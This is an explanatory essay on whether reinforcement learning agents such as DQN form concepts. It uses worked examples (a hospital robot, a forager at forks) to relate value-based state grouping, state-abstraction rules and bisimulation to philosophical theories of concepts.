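# Do Reinforcement Learning Agents Form Concepts?

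## Reinforcement learning and the question of concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or a controller that steers a robot, learns from experience which actions work best. Its only feedback is a number after each step, which is higher when things have gone well. It gets no labelled examples, unlike a system trained to tell cats from dogs. Yet these agents often come to treat situations that look quite different as alike, because the situations are about equally promising.

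Some writers see the beginnings of concepts in reinforcement learning agents. In 2015, Kaj Sotala wrote on the discussion site LessWrong that a program trained to play Space Invaders had "a primitive concept space". Most philosophers and psychologists who study concepts require more than that, though they disagree about what else is needed.

### States, rewards and values

For example, a hospital delivery robot might have a nearly flat battery. Five places lie in a row from west to east: storeroom, corridor, lobby, charger, kitchen. At each step the robot moves one place west or east, but if it tries to move past either end of the row, it hits a wall and stays where it is. It receives a reward of 5 for reaching the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step.

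The robot's place in the row is its *state*, "west" and "east" are its *actions*, and the 5 or 0 is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. The robot's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and set here to 0.9, does the shrinking. If the rewards after the present moment are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted total is

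r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *value* V of a state is the total the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows a given policy. Take the lobby, under the policy of always heading for the charger. Standing in the lobby pays nothing. But the next step pays 5, so the lobby has a value of 5. The corridor is one step further away and has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the storeroom has a value of 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. (Some writers discount the very next reward too, which would make the lobby worth 4.5. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

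Julia Haas makes the same distinction with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because it is a step toward drinking the coffee.

The *action value* Q is the discounted total reward to expect from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. If the robot goes west from the lobby, it gets 0 now and moves to the corridor, which has a value of 4.5, so the action value is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. An agent that has the right action values needs no further plan, because it can pick the action with the highest value in each state.

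| State | V, heading for the charger | Q of going west | Q of going east | V, moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 4.05 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 2.14 |
| Corridor | 4.50 | 3.65 | 4.50 | 2.62 |
| Lobby | 5.00 | 4.05 | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Kitchen | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.55 |

The lobby and the kitchen have the same value, though they may look nothing alike. But the right action in one is wrong in the other, so they belong together if states are grouped by V but not if they are grouped by Q. The match also depends on the policy. If the robot tosses a coin at every step, the kitchen has the higher value, because a robot in the lobby can wander down the corridor and a robot in the kitchen has nowhere else to go. "States of similar value" is therefore well defined only once the value function and the policy are specified.

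In most tasks, the outcome of an action depends partly on chance. *Reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter from MIT Press, gives the example of a penguin on slippery ice that moves in its intended direction only half the time. The definitions stay the same, except that each possible next state is weighted by its probability.

### How a network learns them

The robot has to estimate the numbers in the table from experience, usually by correcting an earlier guess using a later one. Haas borrows an example from weather forecasting. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent. On Tuesday the forecast for Saturday drops to 60 per cent. The forecaster could wait until Saturday to see how good Monday's forecast was, but can also lower it on Tuesday, since Tuesday's forecast is based on more information.

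*Q-learning* applies this idea to action values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to it in the new state, and α is a small step size, say 0.1. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one.

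The robot starts in the corridor with every estimate at zero. On its first trip east through the lobby to the charger, only the estimate for "east from the lobby" changes, rising from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip, "east from the corridor" rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, because the estimate for the next step is no longer zero. Over many trips, the value of the charger spreads backwards along the row. Estimates that are too high also get corrected downwards. In the textbook's penguin example, one correction lowers an action's estimate from about 1.20 to 1.12, which makes another action the best one and so changes the policy. With a table of estimates, the method converges on the right numbers as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is why such agents occasionally take a random action.

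A table works for four rooms but not for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, or for a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. Engineers therefore replace the table with a neural network, which is a chain of layers made of simple numerical units. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the later layers multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and typically puts the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The last layer holds the output, here one estimate of Q for each action. The layers in between are called *hidden layers*, and nobody specifies what their numbers should be.

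For each screen, a hidden layer of 100 units holds a list of 100 numbers. That list is the network's *representation* of the state at that layer. Researchers can treat it as a point in 100-dimensional space and check which states lie close together.

The best-known network of this kind is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015. Its input is the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. It needs more than one frame because a single frame does not show which way anything is moving. Training follows the Q-learning rule, with the network's weights in place of the table's entries. The program compares the network's estimate for the action taken with the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the square of the difference. Two additions keep training stable. The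 program draws its training examples at random from a store of past experience, and it computes the target with an older copy of the network, updated only periodically, so that the target does not shift every time the weights change.

DQN was trained from scratch on each of 49 games, with about 38 days of play per game, and reached a level comparable to a professional games tester. It made almost no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

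The error in this training has no term for a spaceship, a wall or a charger, so it does not directly require the hidden layers to represent them. The weights change only to make estimates of future reward more consistent with one another. If the network comes to encode spaceships, it does so because they help to predict the score. DQN computes action values directly from the last hidden layer, so two states with the same representation there must get the same values. But states with the same values can be far apart in that layer, because many different lists of numbers can produce the same output. Researchers therefore have to examine the layer to find out whether states with similar values lie close together.

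DQN is a *model-free* agent: it learns what actions are worth without learning what they lead to. A *model-based* agent learns, or receives from its designers, a model of the environment that predicts the next state and reward for each action, and it plans by searching through the possibilities. Haas links the first to habit and the second to the deliberation of a chess player who thinks three moves ahead. (A further family of methods adjusts the policy directly, with or without estimates of value alongside.)

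The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the hospital moves the charger to the far side of the storeroom. A model-based robot that learns of the move can correct one fact and work out new values for every room. The Q-learning robot has no separate record of where the charger is. It stores only values that are now out of date, so it will keep heading east until enough failed trips have lowered the values for that direction.

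### What concepts are supposed to do

*Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence's (2023) entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, introduces concepts as "the building blocks of thoughts", which makes them crucial to categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making. For example, a nurse who has the concept of a charger can sort chargers from other boxes on the wall. When she recognises one, she can infer that it needs mains power. She can remember what she learns about chargers and apply it to the next one. She can also combine the concept with others to form an unlimited number of thoughts, such as that the charger in the kitchen is broken or that no charger is older than the building. Her concept refers to chargers, so if she mistakes a printer for a charger in bad light, she has a false thought about chargers.

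Value-trained agents have their best claim to concepts in guiding decisions, and people also group things differently as their goals change. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, observe that a hungry person views nearby objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person views the same objects as possible sources of heat. They compare this to a learning agent's state representations, which describe the features of the environment that matter for its behaviour. The comparison is good but limited, because a cold person who sees a chair as firewood still has the concept of a chair and can return to it once the room is warm. It is much less clear that a model-free agent has a concept it can return to when its goal changes.

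### Three questions about concepts

Arguments about whether a creature or machine "has concepts" often conflate several questions. Khalidi (2023) distinguishes five: what type of entity a concept is, what gives it its content, how thinkers acquire it, what it takes to possess it, and what happens when it becomes active on a given occasion. He thinks that researchers sometimes work at cross purposes because they are answering different questions. For artificial agents, the questions about type, content and possession cause the most difficulty.

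In *The Ontology of Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2007) find that the two dominant views in contemporary philosophy are that concepts are mental representations and that they are abstract objects. Most cognitive scientists accept the first view, on which a concept is a particular item in the mind and a component of beliefs and desires. Those who favour the second identify concepts with meanings, which different minds can grasp. Christopher Peacocke, for example, argues that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, and that these can hardly be items in anyone's head. The usual reply is that a type of representation can exist without any instances, just as a word can exist before anyone has uttered it. Others, including Michael Dummett, hold that concepts are abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Dummett objects that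 a mental representation would need interpreting just as a spoken word does, and so explains nothing. His critics reply that abilities alone don't explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

The mental-representation view suits trained networks best, since most of the evidence about them concerns patterns of activity. But philosophers use the word "representation" more strictly than engineers, who apply it to any activity pattern that encodes a state. Philosophers also require the pattern to have *content*, meaning that it must be about something and can therefore be correct or mistaken.

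The second question is what gives a concept that content. Externalists explain it by factors outside the thinker, such as causal contact with actual chargers, and internalists by the thinker's own perspective on the world.

The third question is what a thinker needs to possess a concept. Khalidi contrasts "intellectualists", who require language and higher cognitive abilities, with "minimalists", who would allow that infants and animals have concepts. As he describes them, even the minimalists require certain abilities to combine concepts as well as an ability to discriminate, so sorting alone would not satisfy either camp.

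Suppose that someone examines the hospital robot's network and finds a hidden unit that is active in the lobby and the kitchen and inactive everywhere else. The unit's activity is at least the right type of thing to be a mental representation, but its content is still unclear. It might be about the charger next door, about 5 points of reward one step away, or about nothing. Because the charger and the reward always went together in training, the activity would look the same in each case. Whether the robot possesses a concept is a separate question, which depends on what else it can do with this unit besides move.

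The main accounts of concepts differ mainly over structure and content. On the classical theory, a concept is a definition, so BACHELOR is made up of UNMARRIED and MAN. On the prototype theory, it is a set of typical features, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. Exemplar theorists replace the features with memories of particular instances. On the "theory theory", a concept is like a term in a scientific theory and gets its content from its role in that theory. Conceptual atomists deny that the concepts behind single words have any such internal structure, and hold that these concepts get their content from a relation to the world. Pluralists accept several kinds of structure, while eliminativists conclude from the same variety that psychology should abandon the notion of a concept. Gareth Evans's generality constraint applies across these accounts and concerns what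 it takes to possess concepts. It requires that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F.

The hospital robot's values group the lobby with the kitchen because each is one step away from 5 points of reward. The two rooms need not share a colour, a shape or any furniture. An agent that comes to represent them alike for this reason alone has certainly sorted its states. The question is which other functions of a concept this grouping has: whether it supports inferences about anything besides how much reward is coming, stores knowledge the agent can use for another purpose, combines with other groupings into something like a thought, or refers to anything in the world about which the agent could be wrong.

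## The argument that concepts are tools for getting reward

Kaj Sotala's remark about Space Invaders rests on an argument about why creatures have concepts. In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, Sotala (2015) starts from evolution: creatures that are good at finding food and mates and at avoiding danger tend to leave more offspring. No fixed list of responses could cover every situation they will face, so they have to be able to learn. Sotala very roughly divides the brain into a part that gives rewards, for example when a hungry animal eats, and a part that learns how to get as much reward as possible. What the learning part discovers in one situation is more useful if it also applies to others where the same action brings reward, so the learning part should come to treat those situations alike.

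Suppose that an action in state s1 brings a reward, and that each of four other states, s2 to s5, offers an action that leads to s1. Sotala expects a creature to develop a common concept for being in s2 to s5. That concept should be closer to the concept of s1 than to the concept of a state many actions away. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, s1 has a value of 10, s2 to s5 each have a value of 9, and a state ten steps from s1 has a value of about 3.5. On this view, concepts are "cognitive tools that are used for getting rewards". As evidence, Sotala points to DeepMind's map of Space Invaders, in which DQN's representations of screens with similar values tend to lie close together even if the screens look different.

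The part about learning is plausible, but equal values do not produce a common representation by themselves. A hospital robot that keeps its estimates in a table can learn that the lobby and the kitchen each have a value of 5 without connecting the two entries. A common representation helps when experience is scarce. If the hospital raises the reward for reaching the charger to 8, a robot that treats the two rooms as one kind of place can learn the new value in either room and apply it in both, while the robot with the table has to learn it separately in each.

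The argument also treats different kinds of similarity as the same. Sotala first describes situations in which "a certain action" brings the reward, but s2 to s5 may each need a different action, as the lobby and the kitchen do. Situations can also be similar in value but many steps apart. In a hospital with two chargers, for example, the rooms beside them would be equally valuable but might be far apart. Sotala says the program's concept space reflects both value and distance in steps, though the colours on the map show only value.

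### Where a grouping becomes a concept

The premises mention situations, actions and rewards, but the word "concept" appears only in the conclusion. The argument would work just as well if the conclusion said "habit" or "internal signal" instead. Even if every concept is a tool for getting reward, so are some things that aren't concepts, such as the claws and reflexes that help an animal get food.

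In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) fills the gap with a definition. Sotala repeats the argument about s1 to s5, grants that theorists disagree about what concepts are, and loosely defines them as points or regions in a conceptual space, where similar things lie close together (orange is nearer to red than to green). Higher-level concepts are at least partly defined in terms of lower-level ones. A cluster of Space Invaders screens easily counts as a region in such a space, but this makes it a concept only by definition. To justify calling it a concept, Sotala would need to show that it also serves some of the other functions that concepts serve.

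Sotala's examples from human and animal psychology suggest that grouping by value doesn't fully explain concepts. The psychologists Roseman and Smith, whom Sotala quotes, observe that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if the person sees each as the loss of something valued. Sotala proposes that a learner uses such emotions to judge which situations to treat as similar. This is a good human parallel to the Space Invaders map, because the two events have little in common physically. But a person saddened by both can still tell them apart, and uses the concepts of birth and death to think about each separately.

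Rats usually dislike and avoid an intensely salty taste. But in an experiment Sotala cites, Tindell and colleagues found that rats deprived of salt start to want it even before they have tasted it in that condition. Sotala takes this as a sign that the brain recomputes values as the body's needs change. The result also counts against the idea that the rats grouped things only by past reward. A learner that had only classed salt as bad would have no reason to seek it out, so the rats must have stored some information about salt besides how good or bad it had been.

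Much of the essay is about what happens to concepts when someone learns something new. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. Aeroplanes made that unworkable, so Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala explains this as people redefining ownership in the way that best served what they already valued, because landowners lost little under the new definition and it made air travel possible. Similarly, a physicist who learns that quantum mechanics has no well-defined "location" doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because the everyday concept still helps the physicist stay alive. Sotala hopes that an AI could hold on to its concepts in the same way.

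This is a reasonable account of why one definition beats another. But Congress could evaluate a definition of ownership that nobody had lived under, because its members could already think about land, height and trespass separately. It is hard to see how a learner that only groups situations by past reward could do the same.

### Objections under the essay

In the comments, Sotala added the caveat that people also seem to learn by building models of their surroundings without any reward for doing so, as when children discover that the volume of a glass is different from its height. People find novelty rewarding, and curiosity drives them to form concepts that summarise what they have seen more compactly. But Sotala noted that people are curious about different subjects, which suggests that various kinds of reward guide even curiosity.

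The reply saves the theory by broadening what counts as reward. Differences in curiosity show that something steers it, but that something need not be reward. And if better prediction is itself a reward, the resulting concepts will reflect how the world behaves, whether or not that relates to food or danger. DQN was rewarded only for the game score, not for better prediction, so it is a much purer test of Sotala's idea than any animal.

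One reader objected that most concept formation has nothing to do with reward for the whole individual. The reader argued that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, and that although small parts of the brain may have reward-like mechanisms, it would be a fallacy to treat these as rewards to the person. Another reader suggested a compromise, in which reward matters less near the senses and more near the brain's reward circuits. The objection has some force for brains, but in DQN the reward to the whole agent does shape each part, because training adjusts every weight to reduce the same error in predicting that reward.

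A third commenter asked whether the program had the concepts of a ship, a shield, a bullet or a group of invaders. The commenter said a human player would soon cope if the ship fired from the top of the screen to the bottom, and asked whether the program would too. The commenter also asked what the program would predict if it watched the ship fly up and collide with the invaders, and pointed out that DeepMind had trained a separate network for each game, so no single agent had concepts it could take from one game to another.

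DQN is model-free, so it has no internal simulator, contrary to one reply, and its action values are all it has that bears on the collision question. Researchers can test whether an agent would cope with the upside-down game, and they have since tried agents on similarly altered games. This is a fair question to ask about concepts because someone with separate concepts of the ship and of firing can change one belief about how the ship fires and keep the rest.

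Other readers suggested that the program has concepts that are alien to us. One argued that the program's world really consists of coordinates and patterns of movement, and that the picture on the screen is only there to help humans. But DQN receives only the picture, so it would have to work out any coordinates itself. The same reader was willing to bet that researchers could find the player's position, the height of the invaders and something like the aim of a shot in the network's representations. The bet is useful because a probe could settle it. Without a test like this, "alien concept" is just a name for whatever is in the network. Concepts can be unlike ours, but we need some reason besides resemblance to call them concepts.

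### States defined by goals

Amir and colleagues make the link between concepts and goals exact, and they do so without assuming a reward function. In their framework an *experience* is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A policy produces a probability distribution over experiences, which gives the likelihood of each possible sequence. A *goal* is a preference relation over these distributions, meaning that it ranks one as at least as good as another. Two distributions are equally preferred if each is at least as good as the other. A *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a class of equally preferred distributions. The set of telic states for a goal g is

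S_g = Δ(H) / ∼_g

where Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over experiences, and dividing by ∼_g means sorting them into classes that are equally good for g. The same experience can thus belong to different states under different goals, and two very different experiences can belong to the same one. Maximising a sum of rewards is one special case. A goal can also depend on order, for instance if the agent likes a certain observation only when it follows a certain action.

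Their simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers that each win with a fixed probability. The agent's goal is a particular number of wins, so two policies fall into the same telic state if they produce the same number of wins on average. Suppose the left lever wins 80 per cent of the time and the right lever 40 per cent, and the agent wants seven wins from ten pulls. If it pulls the left lever with probability θ, it can expect 4 + 4θ wins, which comes to six if it chooses at random.

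To improve, the agent looks for the distribution in the desired state that is closest to what its present policy produces. The distance to it, R, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The chance that N runs of the policy will look as if they came from the desired state shrinks roughly as e^(−NR), so a smaller R makes the desired kind of experience more likely. In this example, the closest distribution with seven wins on average has the left lever in about 54 per cent of pulls, so the agent shifts its policy in that direction. Repeated corrections bring the policy to 75 per cent, which gives the seven wins. Amir and colleagues compare the result to "probability matching", people's habit in repeated choices of spreading their choices across the options instead of always picking the better one.

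If both levers produced wins equally often, every policy would fall into the same telic state. The agent's state representation would then not include the difference between left and right, however easy it was to see.

They also applied the framework to data from rats in a task by Roesch and colleagues. A rat sniffed an odour at a central port and then poked its nose into one of two wells for a sugary drink. One odour meant the drink was in the left well, another meant it was in the right, and a third meant the rat could choose either. Within each block of trials, one well gave the drink sooner or gave more of it. The wells switched roles between blocks without any signal.

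For each rat, Amir and colleagues scored the sequence of trials by a weighted sum of large drinks minus small ones, short delays minus long ones, and pokes to the right minus pokes to the left. They found the weights that gave that rat's behaviour the highest score per trial, and did the same for simulated rats that were given the same odours and payoffs but chose at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights on drink size and short delays, but not on side. Their behaviour also matched their fitted goals significantly better. In one rat, higher telic states were associated with longer reaction times but not significantly correlated with the number of trials completed.

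The analysis recovers preferences that researchers already knew rats had, which is a sensible check on the method. But the reaction times of a single animal are weak evidence that rats divide their experience into telic states. Amir and colleagues make a prediction that would test this more directly. They predict that activity in the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, two brain areas that seem to encode an animal's state, should change with the animal's goals.

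Unlike Sotala's argument, this version defines exactly what an agent's groupings are, but it is less clear that they are concepts. Amir and colleagues propose that people form the concept of fire, for example, because a desire for warmth leads them to see certain things as similar. But the concept of fire applies to things, while a telic state is a class of distributions over whole sequences of experience. If lighting a fire and putting on a coat leave a cold person equally satisfied, both belong to the same telic state, which therefore doesn't distinguish a fire from a coat.

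The framework also doesn't explain where observations and actions come from. The analysis of the rat study takes the observations "left odour" and "big amount" as given. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their account of states leaves observations and actions to be explained, and they suggest that goals may shape those too. As for where goals come from, they propose that agents may prefer goals whose states are easier to control, an idea that Amir and Langdon take up with Stas Tiomkin in another 2024 paper.

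### Which concepts are worth having

An agent that knows its goal must still work out how finely to divide the world, because every extra distinction takes time to learn and memory to store. In *Concepts in Bounded Rationality*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Abel (2019) asks which concepts suit an agent with limited time, memory and experience. He argues that a good set of concepts strikes the right balance between simplicity and good decisions.

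Abel follows the psychologist Susan Carey in treating concepts as the atoms of thought, but stays neutral on the details. He focuses on concepts of states, such as whether the dough has risen, and of actions, such as kneading it. His main example is Matt, a man who has never seen a kitchen. If Matt could only twitch his muscles at random and wait for a reward, he would be as likely to start a fire as to bake a loaf. He needs concepts like flour, water and oven, and they have to carry over to new cases. A master baker, for instance, can use a bowl with an unfamiliar diameter.

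Simple concepts make learning and planning easier. Abel describes a hallway with 23 states and four actions, which an agent can redescribe as a narrow strip with eight states and two actions. That cuts the combinations of state and action from 92 to 16. An agent that looks five steps ahead has 1,024 possible action sequences to consider with four actions, but only 32 with two.

Taken to its limit, the same reasoning would favour lumping the whole world into a single state. Planning would then be effortless and useless. Abel therefore also measures how much the agent loses by thinking in simpler terms. If φ is the rule that assigns states to groups, the loss is

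min over π_φ of max over s of | V*(s) − V^(π_φ)(s) |

Here V* is the value of each state under the best possible policy, and π_φ is any policy that the agent can express in terms of its groups. The formula measures how far the best policy that the concepts allow falls short of the best possible policy, from the starting state where the gap is largest.

For the hospital robot, this measure favours a different grouping from Sotala's. Suppose the robot must choose one fixed action for each group. If it groups the lobby with the kitchen because both are worth 5, it will go the wrong way from one of them and never reach the charger, so the loss is 5. If it instead groups the storeroom, corridor and lobby as "west of the charger" and leaves the kitchen as "east of the charger", it can act perfectly with just two groups, even though the three western rooms have different values.

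How much simplicity is worth depends on a number β, which is zero or greater. At zero, only having few concepts matters, and decisions matter more as β grows. As a rough illustration, we can score each way of grouping the robot's four rooms by adding the number of groups to β times the loss, where lower scores are better. At β = 1, a single group scores 6, the east–west division scores 2 and four separate rooms score 4. At β = 0.1, the single group scores best, at 1.5, even though it leaves the robot stranded in some rooms.

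Abel proposes a technique from information theory, which studies how far a message can shrink before it loses something important. For example, a short code for a landscape painting might record that it shows mountains at sunrise, but not every leaf. Similarly, Abel's agent keeps only the information it needs to predict an expert's choices. It merges states in which the expert acts alike and separates them again where the difference matters. It also uses its own rewards as evidence of which differences matter.

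The need for an expert is a problem for the idea that useful groupings come first and good decisions follow. Abel proves that chess positions can be grouped so that all the positions in a group have the same best move, but anyone who had that grouping would already have solved chess. A learner without a teacher has to improve its concepts and its decisions together, and poor early decisions may lead it to the wrong concepts. Abel also argues that no set of concepts of limited size is best in every environment, because an agent in any one environment could always replace the concepts it keeps for other environments with more useful ones.

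Abel replies to the objection that his assumptions are unrealistic by saying that a theory has to start somewhere and that later work can relax many of these assumptions. For example, an agent can include its recent history in its description of the present state. He also concedes that some human concepts, such as those people use in introspection, are not concepts of states or actions.

Another objection is that people can't choose their concepts, and that the ones they have work well enough anyway. Abel regards both as open empirical questions. Even if people have little control over their concepts, they could still use a theory to work out which ones serve a given purpose. A further objection is that nothing in a human mind seems to correspond to the "size" of a concept set. Abel offers some candidates, such as the number of groups or the number of bits needed to write down the rule that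 assigns states to groups, but admits that none is perfect.

The most damaging objection is that someone has to fix β in advance. Abel accepts that this is a limitation and hopes that research on how agents should divide their thinking time will help. Until it does, his theory can only determine which concepts are best for a given β, and the robot example shows how much the answer depends on β.

Abel also says explicitly that he is ranking sets of concepts. The robot's "west of the charger" gets the highest possible score on his measure, but so would a switch that merely turned the wheels. By Carey's standard, the grouping is a concept only if the robot can use it in thought.

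## Exact ways of grouping states by value

"Similar in value" can mean more than one thing. The hospital robot's lobby and kitchen, for example, match in V but not in Q. Computer scientists have studied these meanings in research on state abstraction, where a rule assigns many states to one group and the agent treats the group as a single state. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the rules that earlier researchers had proposed into five types, which Abel (2020) lists in order in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. The types are relevant to whether agents form concepts because they differ in how much an agent can infer about a state from its group.

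### Six forks in a path

Imagine a forager that comes to a fork and can go left or right. It may meet any of six forks.

| Fork | On the left | On the right | Q* of left | Q* of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | An apple (10) | Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| R | Nothing | An apple (10) | 0 | 10 |
| M | An apple (10) | A fig (9) | 10 | 9 |
| N | A nut (3) | Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| K | Berries (1), then on to P | Nothing | 10 | 0 |
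| P | A pear (10) | Nothing | 10 | 0 |

Every path ends the run except K's left path, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to P. With a discount factor of 0.9, that path is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The last two columns give the optimal action values, written Q*, which are calculated as if the forager chooses as well as possible at any later fork. The value V* of a fork is the larger of its two action values, so it is 3 at N and 10 at every other fork.

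*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines rule A as *finer* than rule B if B merges every pair of states that A merges. B is then *coarser* than A. The five types run from finest to coarsest.

The finest is the *model rule*. Two states s and t may share a group only if each action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same chance of leading into each group. For every action a and every group G,

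R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | t, a)

where T is the probability of moving to state s′ and the sums run over the states s′ in G. This rule merges L with P. It keeps K apart from L, because going left pays 1 in K and 10 in L. Even this rule ignores the difference between an apple and a pear, since it compares only rewards and transitions.

The *every-policy rule* groups two states only if each action has the same Q in both under every policy, including bad ones. Like the model rule, it separates L from K. A forager that always turned right at P would never get the pear, so K's left path would be worth only 1 to it, while L's would still be worth 10. If the forager instead got the pear at P whichever way it turned, K's left path would be worth 10 under every policy, and the every-policy rule would merge K with L. The model rule would still separate them, because a reward of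 10 now is different from 1 now and 10 later.

The *optimal-Q rule* compares action values only under the best policy, so it merges L, K and P. The *action-and-value rule* requires only that the best action and its value match, so it also merges M, where going right is also a good option. The *action rule* requires only that the best action match, so it also merges N, where the forager should go left too but will find much less. Jong and Stone proposed the action rule under the name "policy irrelevance", as an alternative to rules that require the true model of the environment.

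None of the five types groups states by V alone. Grouping by V merges L, R, M, K and P and leaves out only N. It is coarser than the action-and-value rule, since states that share a best action and its value must also share V. It is neither finer nor coarser than the action rule, because it merges L with R, which need opposite actions, and separates L from N, which the action rule merges despite their different values.

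| Rule | What two states must share | Coarsest grouping of the forks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards, and chances of reaching each group | {L, P}, {K}, {M}, {N}, {R} |
| Every-policy | Q of each action under every policy | {L, P}, {K}, {M}, {N}, {R} |
| Optimal-Q | Q of each action under the best policy | {L, K, P}, {M}, {N}, {R} |
| Action-and-value | Best action and its value | {L, K, M, P}, {N}, {R} |
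| Action | Best action | {L, K, M, N, P}, {R} |
| V alone | Value under the best policy | {L, K, M, P, R}, {N} |

Sotala's states s2 to s5, each one step from the same reward, are certain to match only on the last of these rules.

### What an agent can do with a group

An agent that merges states may lose the ability to predict what happens next. Vereecken and colleagues show this with a world of five states. From the first state, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then gives no reward from 2a, but from 2b it gives a reward of 1 and leads to a different state. An agent that merges 2a with 2b can predict the result only if it remembers its previous action. Its groups no longer have the *Markov property*, under which the present state is enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next.

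The optimal-Q rule creates the same problem for the forager. If the forager knows only that it is in the group {L, K, P}, it can't tell whether going left will end the run with a reward of 10 or give a reward of 1 and lead to another fork. Of the five types, only the model rule guarantees groups that an agent can treat as states when making predictions.

An agent can still act perfectly without such predictions. According to Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, an agent that plans with groups instead of states still finds the best policy under every rule except the action rule. Q-learning also finds it under the three finest rules. Under the action-and-value rule, the estimates may never settle, but the action with the highest estimate is still the best one. In the group {L, K, M, P}, for example, the estimate for going right will drift between 0 and 9,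 depending on how often the forager has recently been at M, so it stays below the 10 for going left.

The action rule is riskier. Suppose we replace R with a starting fork S, where the left path gives a reward of 1 and leads to N, and the right path gives no reward and leads to L. Going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. But the action rule merges N with L, so a forager that plans with these groups has a single value for both. Left then looks better, because it gives an immediate reward and seems to lead to an equally good place. The best policy, which is to go right at S and left everywhere else, is easy to express in terms of the groups, but the forager can't find it by working out what each group is worth. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search for a policy directly may still succeed.

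Grouping by V alone does even worse, because the forager would need a single action for both L and R, just as the hospital robot did for the lobby and the kitchen. V is more useful to a model-based agent, which can look ahead to where each path leads and choose the more valuable place.

### Left here, right there

The forks L and R are exact mirror images. The forager must go left in one and right in the other, but the forks can still be merged if we rename the actions "towards the apple" and "away from the apple", because each action then has the same rewards and consequences in both forks.

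An *MDP homomorphism* allows this kind of renaming. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) explain the idea in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* with a two-by-two grid that has its goal in one corner. The two squares next to the goal need different moves, such as up and right, so the model rule puts them in separate groups. Reflecting the grid along its diagonal swaps both the squares and the moves, which shows that the agent faces the same problem in both squares.

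For the forager, a homomorphism would merge L, P and R but leave out M and K. An agent that forms this group is closer to having the idea "fruit on one side and nothing on the other" than an agent that merges all five forks worth 10. A homomorphism would not merge the hospital robot's lobby and kitchen, even with renamed actions, because stepping away from the charger reduces the robot's return more in the lobby than in the kitchen, where it only bumps into a wall.

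In practice, too, sharing a best action is a much weaker condition than equivalence under a homomorphism. Halvagal and colleagues compared pairs of places in a maze and found that 30 per cent had the same best action, but only 2.4 per cent were equivalent under a homomorphism. Of the pairs with the same best action, 5 per cent were also equivalent.

### From equality to distance

Exact rules are sensitive to small differences. If the pear were worth 9.9 instead of 10, the model rule would no longer merge P with L. In a large environment, hardly any two states match exactly. Researchers therefore also use graded versions of these rules.

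The graded version of the model rule starts from *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives them equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each class of bisimilar states. Many writers treat bisimulation as the model rule itself, but *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes the two and finds that bisimulation can give coarser groups. For example, two forks might differ only in that one leads to L and the other to P. The forks are bisimilar because L and P are. But under the model rule, an agent that has not merged L with P cannot merge the forks, because they lead to different groups.

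Ferns, Panangaden and Precup turned bisimulation into a distance in 2004. In one common version, the *bisimulation metric* between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second, W, measures how different the next states are. Turning one set of next-state probabilities into the other means moving probability between states. Each move from state x to state y counts as the amount moved times d(x, y), and W is the smallest possible total. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, the usual method is to start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances settle. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the distance between them is zero.

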